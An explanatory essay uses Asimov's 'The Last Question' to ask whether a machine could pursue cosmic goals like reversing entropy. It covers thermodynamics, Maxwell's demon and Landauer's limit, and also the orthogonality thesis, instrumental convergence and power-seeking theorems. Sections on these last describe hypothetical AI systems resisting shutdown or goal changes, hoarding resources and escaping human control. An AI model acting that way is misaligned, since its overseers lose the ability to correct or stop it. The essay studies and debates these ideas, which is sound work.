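# Could an advanced machine pursue goals on the scale of the universe's future, such as reversing entropy?

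## What the question asks

Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question* follows a computer that works on one problem for ten trillion years. In 2061, when humanity has just learned to run the whole Earth on sunlight, two slightly drunk technicians argue over whether the supply will last forever. One objects that the Sun will burn out, and so will every other star. They bet five dollars on whether anyone could ever undo this, and they ask Multivac, the giant computer they look after. The question is whether people could restore a dead Sun to its youth without any net expenditure of energy or, in Asimov's shorter version, how anyone could massively decrease the total entropy of the universe. Multivac falls silent, then prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

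People of later ages put the same question to Multivac's descendants and get the same reply. A father on a spaceship asks the question to quiet his crying children. Two immortals ask it while worrying about the galaxy filling up. Near the end, a merged humanity asks the machine of its day to keep working on the problem, and the machine agrees. Then the stars go out and the last human mind fuses with the computer, now called AC, which continues to exist only because the question is still unanswered. AC finishes correlating its data and discovers how to reverse entropy. Nobody is left to hear the answer, so AC demonstrates it, saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

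The machine's relation to the problem changes over the story. In 2061 the problem is a query, and Multivac returns one line. Long afterwards it is a standing assignment, and the machine reports that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years. By the end, solving it is AC's only purpose. Asimov never explains how the query became a purpose, which is the step that matters most for real machines. Critics have tended to focus on the human side instead. *Entropy, Extropy, and Transhumanist Eschatology* (2013), a chapter on Asimov's story, finds "the paradox of final ends" in the story's repetitions, meaning that however far a civilisation advances, its long-term thinking reaches the same impasse.

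Whether a real machine could do what AC does breaks down into four questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

- Can a machine have such a goal at all? One view is that it can, because a machine could have any goal, however distant, whatever its level of intelligence.
- Can anyone state the goal coherently? Some critics hold that "reverse entropy" is not a well-defined goal, since entropy has rival definitions. Others hold that nobody can sum up the value of an unending future in a way that would let an agent compare its options.
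- Could the machine achieve it? On one view physics allows delay but not victory. On a more hopeful view the limit might have an escape, somewhere in the parts of physics that remain unsettled.
- Would real training produce it? A sceptical view is that ordinary training, which scores systems on bounded tasks, would not give them cosmic goals.

### Entropy and the second law

A glass of water has large-scale properties such as volume, temperature and pressure. An enormous number of arrangements of its molecules would fit those same properties, and entropy measures how many. In the standard formula, S = k ln W, W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant that sets the units.

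When ice is put in a warm drink, heat flows from the liquid into the ice until everything reaches one temperature. Nobody has ever seen a lukewarm drink separate back into ice and warm liquid. The laws of motion for individual molecules allow it, but the arrangements that spread the energy evenly vastly outnumber those that keep it sorted, so random jostling practically never reverses the mixing. For example, if we record only which half of a box each of 100 gas molecules occupies, exactly one arrangement puts them all on the left, while about 10^29 split them evenly. A glass of water holds nearly 10^25 molecules, so the imbalance there is far greater.

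The second law of thermodynamics generalises from the drink. The total entropy of an isolated system, meaning one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it, almost never falls. ("Almost" because a fluke is possible in principle, and for a very small system it is even likely.)

If the glass is well insulated, the melted drink contains as much energy as before. But while the ice lasted, a tiny engine could have run on the difference in temperature, and now it could not. The drink has lost free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. The energy that Asimov's characters describe as running out is free energy. Heat death is the same condition across the whole universe, a far-future state in which no usable energy differences remain. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to infer such a future in the early 1850s. He thought that only a creative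 act, or something of similar power, could restore what the universe had dissipated, which is roughly how Asimov ended his story a century later.

### Lowering entropy here, and lowering it everywhere

Lowering entropy in one place is routine, and every working refrigerator does it. Suppose a refrigerator's interior is at 275 kelvin (about 2 °C), the kitchen is at 295 kelvin, and the machine pumps 1,000 joules of heat out of the food. When heat leaves or enters something at a steady temperature, its entropy changes by the heat divided by the temperature, so the interior loses 1,000/275, or about 3.6 joules per kelvin. The motor uses perhaps 300 joules of electricity, and the kitchen receives all 1,300 joules, so its entropy rises by 1,300/295, or about 4.4 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises by about 0.8 joules per kelvin. A perfect refrigerator could move the same heat with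 about 73 joules of electricity and leave total entropy unchanged, but no design can reduce the total.

A living cell is in the same position. To build and repair elaborate molecules, it takes in food or sunlight and gives off heat and waste. So neither life nor technology breaks the second law, and an agent that wanted only to keep its own surroundings orderly would have a physically possible goal, as long as it had a supply of free energy and somewhere to put the waste heat.

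In Asimov's spaceship scene, a child learns that everything runs down, like her toy robot, and asks why nobody can put in a new power unit. Her father answers that the stars are the power units. A new battery can revive the robot because something outside the robot charged it. The universe is usually understood to have nothing outside it to draw on, though some physicists doubt that the whole universe has an entropy in the ordinary sense. Later characters in the story gather hydrogen to build small stars, or propose crashing dead stars together to light new ones. Like a refrigerator, these schemes create order in one place by using up free energy, and total entropy keeps rising. Rebuilding one Sun by using up other matter would be an enormous feat of engineering, but still a local repair. The problem is hard because the technicians require that it be done with no net expenditure of energy.

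### How much time there is

*A Dying Universe* (1997), by the astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin, is still the most detailed timetable of the far future. It derives its dates from the physics of stars, galaxies and black holes. It was written just before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and it treats that case only as a possibility. The usual explanation today is a cosmological constant, which is dark energy of unchanging density that makes the expansion accelerate forever. The paper's main dates still hold, because the motion of distant galaxies doesn't affect how quickly stars burn out or black holes evaporate. But the acceleration limits how much of the universe a machine could ever reach. The horizon date below comes from later cosmology, and the others come from Adams and Laughlin.

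| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1.5 × 10^11 | Galaxies outside our own supercluster pass beyond the distance at which anything there could still affect us, or we them |
| about 10^13 | The smallest stars now shining run out of fuel |
| about 10^14 | Ordinary star formation ends for lack of gas, and the last ordinary stars fade soon after |
| 10^15 to 10^23 | Rare collisions and mergers of brown dwarfs, objects too light to burn hydrogen, make an occasional new star |
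| about 10^19 | Most dead stars have drifted out of the galaxy |
| about 10^37 to 10^39 | Protons decay, if they decay at all, and the dead stars disintegrate |
| about 10^65 | Black holes of stellar mass evaporate |
| about 10^98 | Black holes with the mass of a galaxy evaporate |

The table's proton entry is the least certain. Nobody has seen a proton decay, and Adams and Laughlin allow a lifetime anywhere between 10^32 and 10^200 years. If protons are stable, the cooled cores of dead stars last much longer, on one estimate up to 10^1100 years. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production* (2024) argues that these remnants evaporate even if protons are stable, through a process similar to the one that evaporates black holes. That result depends on its authors' earlier claim that the process doesn't need an event horizon (the boundary of a black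 hole, from inside which nothing escapes), so it is less certain than the dates for black holes. The table also assumes that the laws of physics stay constant, which Adams and Laughlin call an "article of faith".

Asimov's ten trillion years (10^13) is close to the lifetime of the smallest stars. In his story nothing is left soon afterwards, but the real universe will probably still have most of its history ahead of it. Black holes will go on releasing energy until about 10^98 years, so a machine that tried to outlast the stars would have far longer to work than AC had, though its energy would be much sparser and arrive more slowly. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits the total energy available, because most of the matter now visible will have moved out of reach long before the stars burn out.

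In the nineteenth-century picture of heat death, everything settles at one constant temperature. Adams and Laughlin point out that endless expansion keeps changing the temperature, and they describe a second version, in which entropy stops increasing in any region that expands along with space and no process there can do work. They left open whether an accelerating universe ends that way. The usual answer now is that with a cosmological constant, the temperature levels off just above absolute zero and entropy approaches a maximum. In either version, an agent that needs free energy eventually runs out of it.

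### What it means for a machine to have a goal

In decision theory, an agent's goal is whatever its choices systematically promote, so a machine can have a goal without feeling or wishing anything. The goal is usually written as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, calculated by multiplying each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it and adding up the results.

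For AC, the simplest such rule would assign 1 if the total entropy of the universe ever falls by some large stated amount, and 0 if it never does. An action's score is then its probability of success. An agent with this utility function would prefer a two-in-a-million chance of success to a one-in-a-million chance, whatever else the two actions did to the world, because nothing else affects the score.

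A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. For AC at the end of the story, reversing entropy is a final goal and collecting data is an instrumental one. For Multivac in 2061, reversing entropy was arguably neither, because its job was to answer the technicians and "insufficient data" was enough to complete that job. The later assignment is open-ended, meaning that there is no date or amount at which the agent is finished.

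How far ahead the agent looks is a separate matter from what it wants. Its planning horizon is the stretch of future whose consequences count in its choices. A chess program that examines positions ten moves deep, and ignores everything beyond, has a horizon of ten moves. The other common device is a discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward. Writing the factor as γ and the reward at step t as r_t, the agent maximises

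r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

With a constant discount factor of γ = 0.99 per year, a reward a century away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward today. A reward a thousand years away counts for about 0.004 per cent as much, and one that arrives when the last stars burn out counts for practically nothing.

A machine that considers only the next day could still contribute to a programme lasting aeons if its operators renewed the assignment every morning. The distant goal would then belong to the operators and would end when they were gone. Asimov's machine carries on alone after the last human mind has merged with it, which requires the goal to be the machine's own.

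### Pursuing and achieving

An agent pursues a goal when the goal guides its choices, and achieves the goal when it is met. Inventors pursued perpetual motion for centuries, although the laws of thermodynamics make it impossible. So a proof that nobody can reverse entropy would not rule out a machine that tries to.

Physics affects whether an agent tries to reverse entropy only through what the agent believes. If the agent were certain that it could never lower total entropy, every action would score 0 under the rule above, and the goal would give it no basis for choosing among them. If it thought some actions were more likely to succeed than others, it could rank them and act on the ranking. When humanity asks the machine in the story whether the problem might be insoluble, the machine replies that no problem is insoluble "in all conceivable circumstances". That belief may well be false,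 but it is enough to keep the machine working.

A machine could also have a milder goal on this scale, such as keeping some free energy available for as long as possible. It could partly succeed, for example by doubling the time before the free energy runs out. For a very long time, it might behave like a machine trying to reverse entropy, since both would begin by saving fuel.

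## The view that a machine could have any goal, however distant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goal, so in principle a machine of nearly any ability could want nearly anything. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it is a possible agent. Bostrom imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi. Another machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone, which is the part of space and time that its actions could ever affect. This goal, though silly, is on the same scale as that of Asimov's computer.

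By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His argument assumes that this skill can serve any end. Satellite navigation, for example, uses much the same search to find the quickest route or the cheapest one, and changes only the rule for scoring routes. If improving the search doesn't change the scoring rule, a planner can become arbitrarily capable and keep the rule it had. That rule could be AC's, which counts only a large fall in total entropy.

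Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception seems to rule out the goal of reversing entropy. That goal is short to state, though it is unclear whether anyone can define it properly, and an agent pursuing it would have good reason to stay intelligent.

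The weakest premise is that improving a machine's search doesn't change its goal. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn something that did change it. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom draws support from this view, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs could motivate action by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

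These arguments concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the mere possibility of hostile AI and then argue as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom does separate the two in his paper, and he warns in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. But he also thinks that a machine devoted to calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That engineering claim depends on how people actually train machines.

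### Would intelligence correct the goal?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. A moral realist might expect a superintelligent machine to discover this, see that a universe full of paperclips is worthless, and stop making them.

Bostrom replies to the realist that even if moral facts exist, and nobody can fully understand them without being moved by them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly to satisfy it, and planning is most of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

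The reply works only because Bostrom's definition is narrow. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this narrowness undermines the larger argument built on the thesis. That argument says that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that AI therefore threatens human survival. Müller and Cannon think the claim about escaping control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to question the frame one is working in. Orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

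One answer is that questioning a frame is different from abandoning a goal. A paperclip machine might need to ask whether steel is the right material, whether Earth is the right place to work, and whether the stars will last, but these are all questions about means. It could also ask whether paperclips are worth making, but it would need some standard to answer by, and its existing goal is the obvious candidate. Müller and Cannon could respond that an agent limited to that standard isn't generally intelligent. The dispute would then be about whether general intelligence brings new standards with it. Pursuing AC's goal also requires less of a machine than the argument they attack does. The machine has to be good enough at physics and engineering to work on the problem, but it doesn't have to escape anyone's control.

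### How a small goal becomes a cosmic project

A machine could also take on a cosmic project in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless something counteracts them. His usual example is a chess robot. It has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when switched off. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources that AI systems will want. A chess robot would therefore have a use for free energy, which Asimov's characters were running out of.

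Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The argument for survival applies to final goals that extend some way into the future, which includes any goal about the far future.

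A machine would seek more resources, the argument goes, because it could get them with little effort. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it can settle a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Even a small benefit from the extra matter would then justify the launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe for defences and for computers to work out better plans. If the agent has no serious rivals, Bostrom expects it to keep spreading until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach.

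Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off. A more practical exception would be a goal with a set amount, such as making only 32 paperclips, since the machine should stop once it has made them. Bostrom replies that a machine that maximises expected utility would never be quite certain of its count, so it could test the clips again and gather resources for more tests. But this holds only if testing doesn't use up anything the machine values and no other action has higher expected utility.

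The incentive to keep testing is very weak. If success is worth 1 and the machine is already 99.9999 per cent sure, all further tests together can add at most one millionth to its score. A penalty of two millionths for continuing would make it stop. So a goal of a set amount doesn't guarantee that a machine will stop, but designers can easily make it stop if they can control the goal that precisely. With an open-ended goal, each extra paperclip adds as much as the last.

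### Paperclips now or a longer future

Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible to exist for as long as possible. Its score is the number of clips multiplied by the number of years they last. It has gathered all the free energy it can reach, a fixed stock of E units, and each clip costs a units to make. Powering the machine and protecting the collection costs m units a year, however many clips there are. When the energy runs out, the clips decay. If the machine makes N clips at the start, its remaining energy lasts for

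T = (E − aN) / m years,

and its score is N × T.

To divide its stock well, the machine should make the last unit of energy spent on each use add the same amount to the score. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls this the "resource balance principle". One more unit spent on manufacture makes 1/a clips, which last T years, so it adds T/a. One more unit spent on upkeep preserves all N clips for another 1/m years, so it adds N/m. These gains are equal when aN = mT. Since aN is the energy spent on manufacture and mT is the energy spent on upkeep, the machine should spend half its energy on each.

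For example, suppose the machine has a million units of energy, each clip takes 1 unit to make, and upkeep takes 100 units a year. The machine makes 500,000 clips and keeps them for 5,000 years, which gives 2.5 billion clip-years. If it put 90 per cent of the energy into clips, it would have 900,000 of them for 1,000 years, or 0.9 billion clip-years. Until half the energy has gone to upkeep, the next unit adds more clip-years there than it would if used to make another clip. For this machine, heat death is the date when the energy runs out. It will use half its energy to postpone that date, although its utility function doesn't include entropy.

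Whether a paperclip-making machine would plan for the distant future depends on what it counts and how much energy its clips require. Suppose it counts the total years its clips exist, and it has E units of energy, uses a units to make each of N clips, and needs m units a year to maintain each one. Its score is then (E − aN)/m, which falls with every clip added, so the best plan is to make one paperclip and guard it for as long as possible. If the machine instead counts every clip ever made, whether or not it lasts, spending a unit of energy on the future is worthwhile only if it saves or gains more than one unit for making clips later. Such a machine might stop stars from wasting their fuel, but it would eventually turn all the energy into paperclips and then have no reason to preserve the universe.

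A discount factor makes an even bigger difference. If the machine in the numerical example discounts by 0.99 a year, its best plan is to keep the clips for about 455 years instead of 5,000, and to spend less than 5 per cent of its energy on upkeep. Bostrom argues that discounting alone wouldn't stop an agent from expanding, because it reduces the present value of the resources spent on a probe launched in 100 million years as much as the present value of what the probe collects. He adds that this is true only up to a constant factor. The factor depends on the delay between launch and return. At 0.99 a year, a probe that takes a thousand years to return anything must bring back about 23,000 times the resources spent on it. A machine that discounts this heavily would collect only resources that give a quick return, and would leave the stars to burn out.

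The machine would treat reversing entropy as a research project that uses some of its energy. If it does not discount the future, and upkeep takes the same energy each year however large the collection is, its best possible score grows with the square of its energy stock. A discovery that multiplied the stock by ten would multiply the score by a hundred, so spending 1 per cent of the stock on the search would be worthwhile if the chance of success were better than about 1 in 5,000. If success meant unlimited free energy, then by the same calculation the search would be worthwhile at any chance above zero, though decision theorists dispute this conclusion.

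### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom argue informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved related results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for simplified worlds called Markov decision processes. Such a world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose among actions that lead to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward after discounting later rewards. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy without error.

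Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can choose which of two places to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

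Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about where an agent ends up in the long run. Suppose that going right leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus some extra places to stay. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards on the left with those on the matching copy gives a reward function that makes right the better choice. So across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, right is the better choice at least as often as left. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an option, they are counting these shuffles.

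The best-known application is to shutdown. Many models represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can settle in many other states. In these models, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will avoid shutdown for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. For most reward functions that could replace the game's score, the best strategy still avoids running straight into a ghost.

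The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or walk down a corridor to ten rooms and stay in one of them, and the reward for each state is drawn independently from the same distribution. With a discount factor of 0, only the next state counts, so the robot compares being off with being in the corridor, and being off has the higher reward half the time. If only the long-run average reward counts, the robot compares being off with staying in each of the ten rooms, and being off has the highest reward one time in eleven.

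The most widely applicable theorems cover this long-run case, where the discount factor is 1. Other results hold for any discount factor but require symmetries that are hard to find in practice. For factors just below 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that cares about events 10^14 years away can hardly discount the future at all, so in this respect the long-run theorems fit it better than they fit most machines.

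The paper also states its limits. In most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Counting every shuffle equally ignores that designers choose rewards on purpose. Seeking power also isn't always optimal. An appendix describes a small world in which one path leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the other is optimal with probability 2/3 when rewards are random. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies.

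### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that resources can be valuable to a machine without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful, for example, but most people don't try to become billionaires because they expect to lose more by trying than they would gain. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

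Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He assigns each complete way the world could go a degree of desirability, independently of the others and favouring none in advance. Between any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, Gallow finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged, and actions that allow more choices later. These biases can be small. In one example with three actions, the most likely choice has a probability of about 38 per cent and the least likely about 29 per cent. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources.

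Gallow's result is compatible with the theorems of Turner and colleagues because the two models randomise different things. In the theorems, rewards are attached to states, and different actions can lead to the same state. Gallow's agent can care about any detail of history, including which action it took, so for every random desire that favours seizing a power station, an equally likely one favours leaving it alone. Gallow's model seems the better one for representing complete ignorance about a machine's goal.

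But we know the paperclip machine's goal is open-ended, and the budget above already accounts for all the resources the machine devotes to the future. Gallow's result therefore doesn't count against that calculation. It does suggest that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be no more likely than not to take up such a project. Gallow also doubts that it is realistic to assume random desires, since a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

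Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's claim needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support a dangerous version of the claim. This is more of a problem for the general thesis than for the paperclip machine, which can compare its options by expected clip-years. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, a machine could give up its paperclip goal without making a mistake in reasoning, though it doesn't follow that it would.

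The most recent challenge comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *What power seeking theorems do not show* had already raised five challenges to results like those of Turner and colleagues. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. The claim that a machine with an open-ended goal would have a reason to postpone heat death is much easier to support, because it depends only on the goal, the discount factor and what the machine would have to give up. Someone could accept Thorstad's criticism and still believe that claim, but they couldn't assume that advanced machines in general would take up the same project, whatever their goals.

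## The view that physics allows delay but not victory

A machine with a reason to postpone heat death would also have a reason to find out whether heat death could be prevented. The standard answer from physics is that no amount of intelligence could prevent it, though the machine could keep going for an immensely long time. The argument begins with an old puzzle about whether intelligence can overcome the second law of thermodynamics.

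### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote to Peter Guthrie Tait about an imaginary being that lowers entropy by sorting molecules. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole in it. The being can see every molecule, but it can only open and close a weightless slide over the hole. It lets slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. A becomes hotter and B colder without any work being done, and an engine could run on the difference. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes Maxwell's explanation of why people can't do the same: "Only we can't, not being clever enough." If that were the only obstacle, a machine like AC, which has ten trillion years to improve, might overcome it.

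In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to a simple engine, a box containing a single molecule. The engine works in a cycle, and its surroundings are at temperature T.

1. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in and records "left" or "right" in its memory.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty end.
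4. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it has given to the weight. When it has the whole box to itself again, the demon removes the partition and starts over.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As the volume doubles, the molecule therefore does work of kT ln 2, which de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, put at about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. All of this energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, whose entropy falls by k ln 2. With enough boxes, a machine could apparently run forever on the heat of the surrounding air.

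### Landauer's limit and Bennett's resolution

Szilard was sure that entropy had to rise somewhere in the cycle, but he didn't make clear where. In 1951 Léon Brillouin argued that it rises during the measurement, because the demon needs light to see the molecule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a different source of entropy while studying how thermodynamics constrains computers.

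Landauer considered what happens when a computer resets a bit to 0. The bit may be 0 or 1 beforehand, but the microscopic laws of motion never merge two different histories into one, so the difference between the two starting points must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Halving the number of states the bit could be in lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must therefore gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is Landauer's limit.

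Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, applies the limit to Szilard's engine. Measurement need not use any energy, because a mechanism can reversibly copy the molecule's position, "left" or "right", into a blank memory. But the demon's memory still contains the record at the end of the cycle. The demon must erase it to return to its starting state, and erasing one random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly what the engine produced.

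The demon could put off erasing its records by writing each one in a fresh part of its memory. It would then gain kT ln 2 of work per cycle until it ran out of blank space. By then its memory would be full of random bits, whose entropy would offset what the surroundings had lost. A blank memory is therefore a kind of fuel. The demon uses up its negentropy, the amount by which its entropy falls below the maximum possible. The calculation does not depend on the demon's intelligence. A more intelligent demon might waste less, but it would still need somewhere to keep its records.

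The philosophers John Earman and John Norton designed a demon that seems to avoid erasing anything. It has one routine for "left" and another for "right". The "right" routine ends by switching the memory from R to L, which is reversible because the memory always reads R at that point. Both routines then return to the start of the program. Bennett replies that this return is the erasure, because two different states of the machine lead to the same next state and the record of which routine ran is lost. The machine must therefore release heat at that step.

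Earman and Norton also argue, and Bennett partly concedes, that nobody needs a theory of information to show that a demon obeying the second law will fail, and that no such theory will stop a demon that doesn't obey it. Bennett replies that Landauer's principle shows which steps must dissipate energy, and so corrects the common mistake of assuming that every measurement must. On this defence, the principle explains how a physical demon comes to obey the second law, but it doesn't independently prove the law.

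De Oliveira Junior and colleagues consider the problem of the demon solved, but Kastner rejects the usual solution. In classical physics every molecule has an exact position and speed, so the probabilities in thermodynamics reflect only what an ordinary observer doesn't know. A better-informed observer might therefore be able to do what the demon does, and two other philosophers, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, conclude that a demon is compatible with fundamental physics. Kastner answers that quantum uncertainty belongs to the molecules themselves, and that measuring them produces enough entropy to defeat the demon. For a machine trying to lower total entropy, it makes no difference whether measurement or erasure produces that entropy. It would make a difference if Hemmo and Shenker were right, but nobody has built a device that lowers total entropy over a complete cycle.

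The limit went untested for about five decades, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), until experimenters could follow one particle closely enough to calculate the work and heat. They have since confirmed it with electrical circuits, small magnets, trapped ions and particles held by laser light.

An experiment that seemed to break Landauer's limit shows how easy it is to overlook some of the energy a process uses. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, stored a bit in a tiny vibrating strip that could settle to the left or right of a midpoint. A feedback circuit created these two resting positions by switching a voltage whenever the strip crossed the midpoint. To erase the bit, they slowly merged the two positions, moved the single one to the left and then restored the pair, so that the strip ended on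 the left wherever it had started. On average, this normally takes the amount of energy set by Landauer's limit. When they delayed the switch until the strip had overshot the midpoint, the average fell to 78 per cent of the limit.

Each late switch cooled the strip by removing a little energy from it. But a circuit that switches late has to store which side the strip came from, and Dago and Bellon conclude that this memory acts as a small Maxwell's demon. If the overshoot were very large, the measured work would be zero, and the energy needed to erase the circuit's own bit, which the measurement leaves out, would equal Landauer's limit.

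### Waiting for a fluke

Total entropy almost never falls, but a machine might wait for it to fall. By the formula S = k ln W, a condition whose entropy is lower by ΔS has e^(-ΔS/k) times as many microscopic arrangements. If all arrangements are equally likely, this is also roughly the chance of finding the system in that condition at any given moment. For N gas molecules all in the left half of a box, ΔS is Nk ln 2 and the chance is 1 in 2^N.

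Once 250 grams of tea in a mug has cooled to room temperature, its entropy would have to fall by about 0.0015 joules per kelvin for one half to warm by half a degree and the other half to cool by the same amount. That drop is about 10^20 times Boltzmann's constant, which is 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the chance of it happening at any moment is about e^(-10^20), or 1 in a number with more than 4 × 10^19 digits. If the tea had a trillion new chances every second until the galaxy-sized black holes evaporate, it would have had fewer than 10^118 of them. A machine that relied on luck to lower the entropy of even a mug of tea would practically never succeed.

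A machine could instead try to collect small flukes, which happen all the time. Bennett considers an engine proposed by the physicist Dennis Gabor, in which one molecule wanders a long cylinder until a trap catches it at one end. The molecule then does work by expanding back into the rest of the cylinder. If the cylinder is 1,024 times as long as the trapped section, the expansion yields kT ln 1,024, or about 6.9 kT. But molecules jostle the trap as well. A trap that gives off energy E when it closes has a chance of about e^(-E/kT) of running backward and releasing the molecule. If E is more than 6.9 kT, the engine runs forward but yields less energy than the trap uses. If E is less, the trap opens so often that the engine runs backward.

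A more ambitious idea is to reverse the molecules' motion. Josef Loschmidt pointed out in the 1870s that if the velocity of every molecule in a gas were reversed, the gas would retrace its history and its entropy would fall. Ludwig Boltzmann supposedly replied, "Go ahead and reverse them." Garner and Vedral (2016), in *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility*, estimated how large an object could be reversed. They assumed that reversing an object requires a complete record of its motion, and they treated the visible universe as the computer keeping that record. The largest object it could have tracked in full detail since the Big Bang would have a radius of about ten microns. If the computer also had to erase its intermediate results as it went, the radius would shrink to about 10^-19 metres, far smaller than a proton.

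Garner and Vedral's estimate requires the machine to track an object in the finest detail that physics is thought to allow, and they accept that coarser tracking would let it reverse larger objects. The estimate also relies on a conjectured limit to how much information a region of space can hold. But a complete record of an object has to be stored outside it, and there is nowhere outside the universe to store a record of the whole universe.

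### Dyson's plan for living forever on a finite supply

A machine that can't restore free energy could still try to make a fixed supply last forever. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for living creatures to do this. He assumed that what matters about a mind is its structure, not its material, so his plan would work equally well for a machine.

Dyson's main assumption was that if you cool a creature and its surroundings by some factor, the creature thinks exactly as before but more slowly by the same factor. He called the amount of thinking done so far "subjective time", which therefore passes at a rate proportional to the temperature T. Each moment of thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, and to get rid of it the creature must give off heat proportional to T. Since these moments also come at a rate proportional to T, the creature needs power proportional to T². A creature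 cooled from 300 kelvin to 3 kelvin would think 100 times more slowly on a ten-thousandth of the power, so each thought would use a hundredth as much energy.

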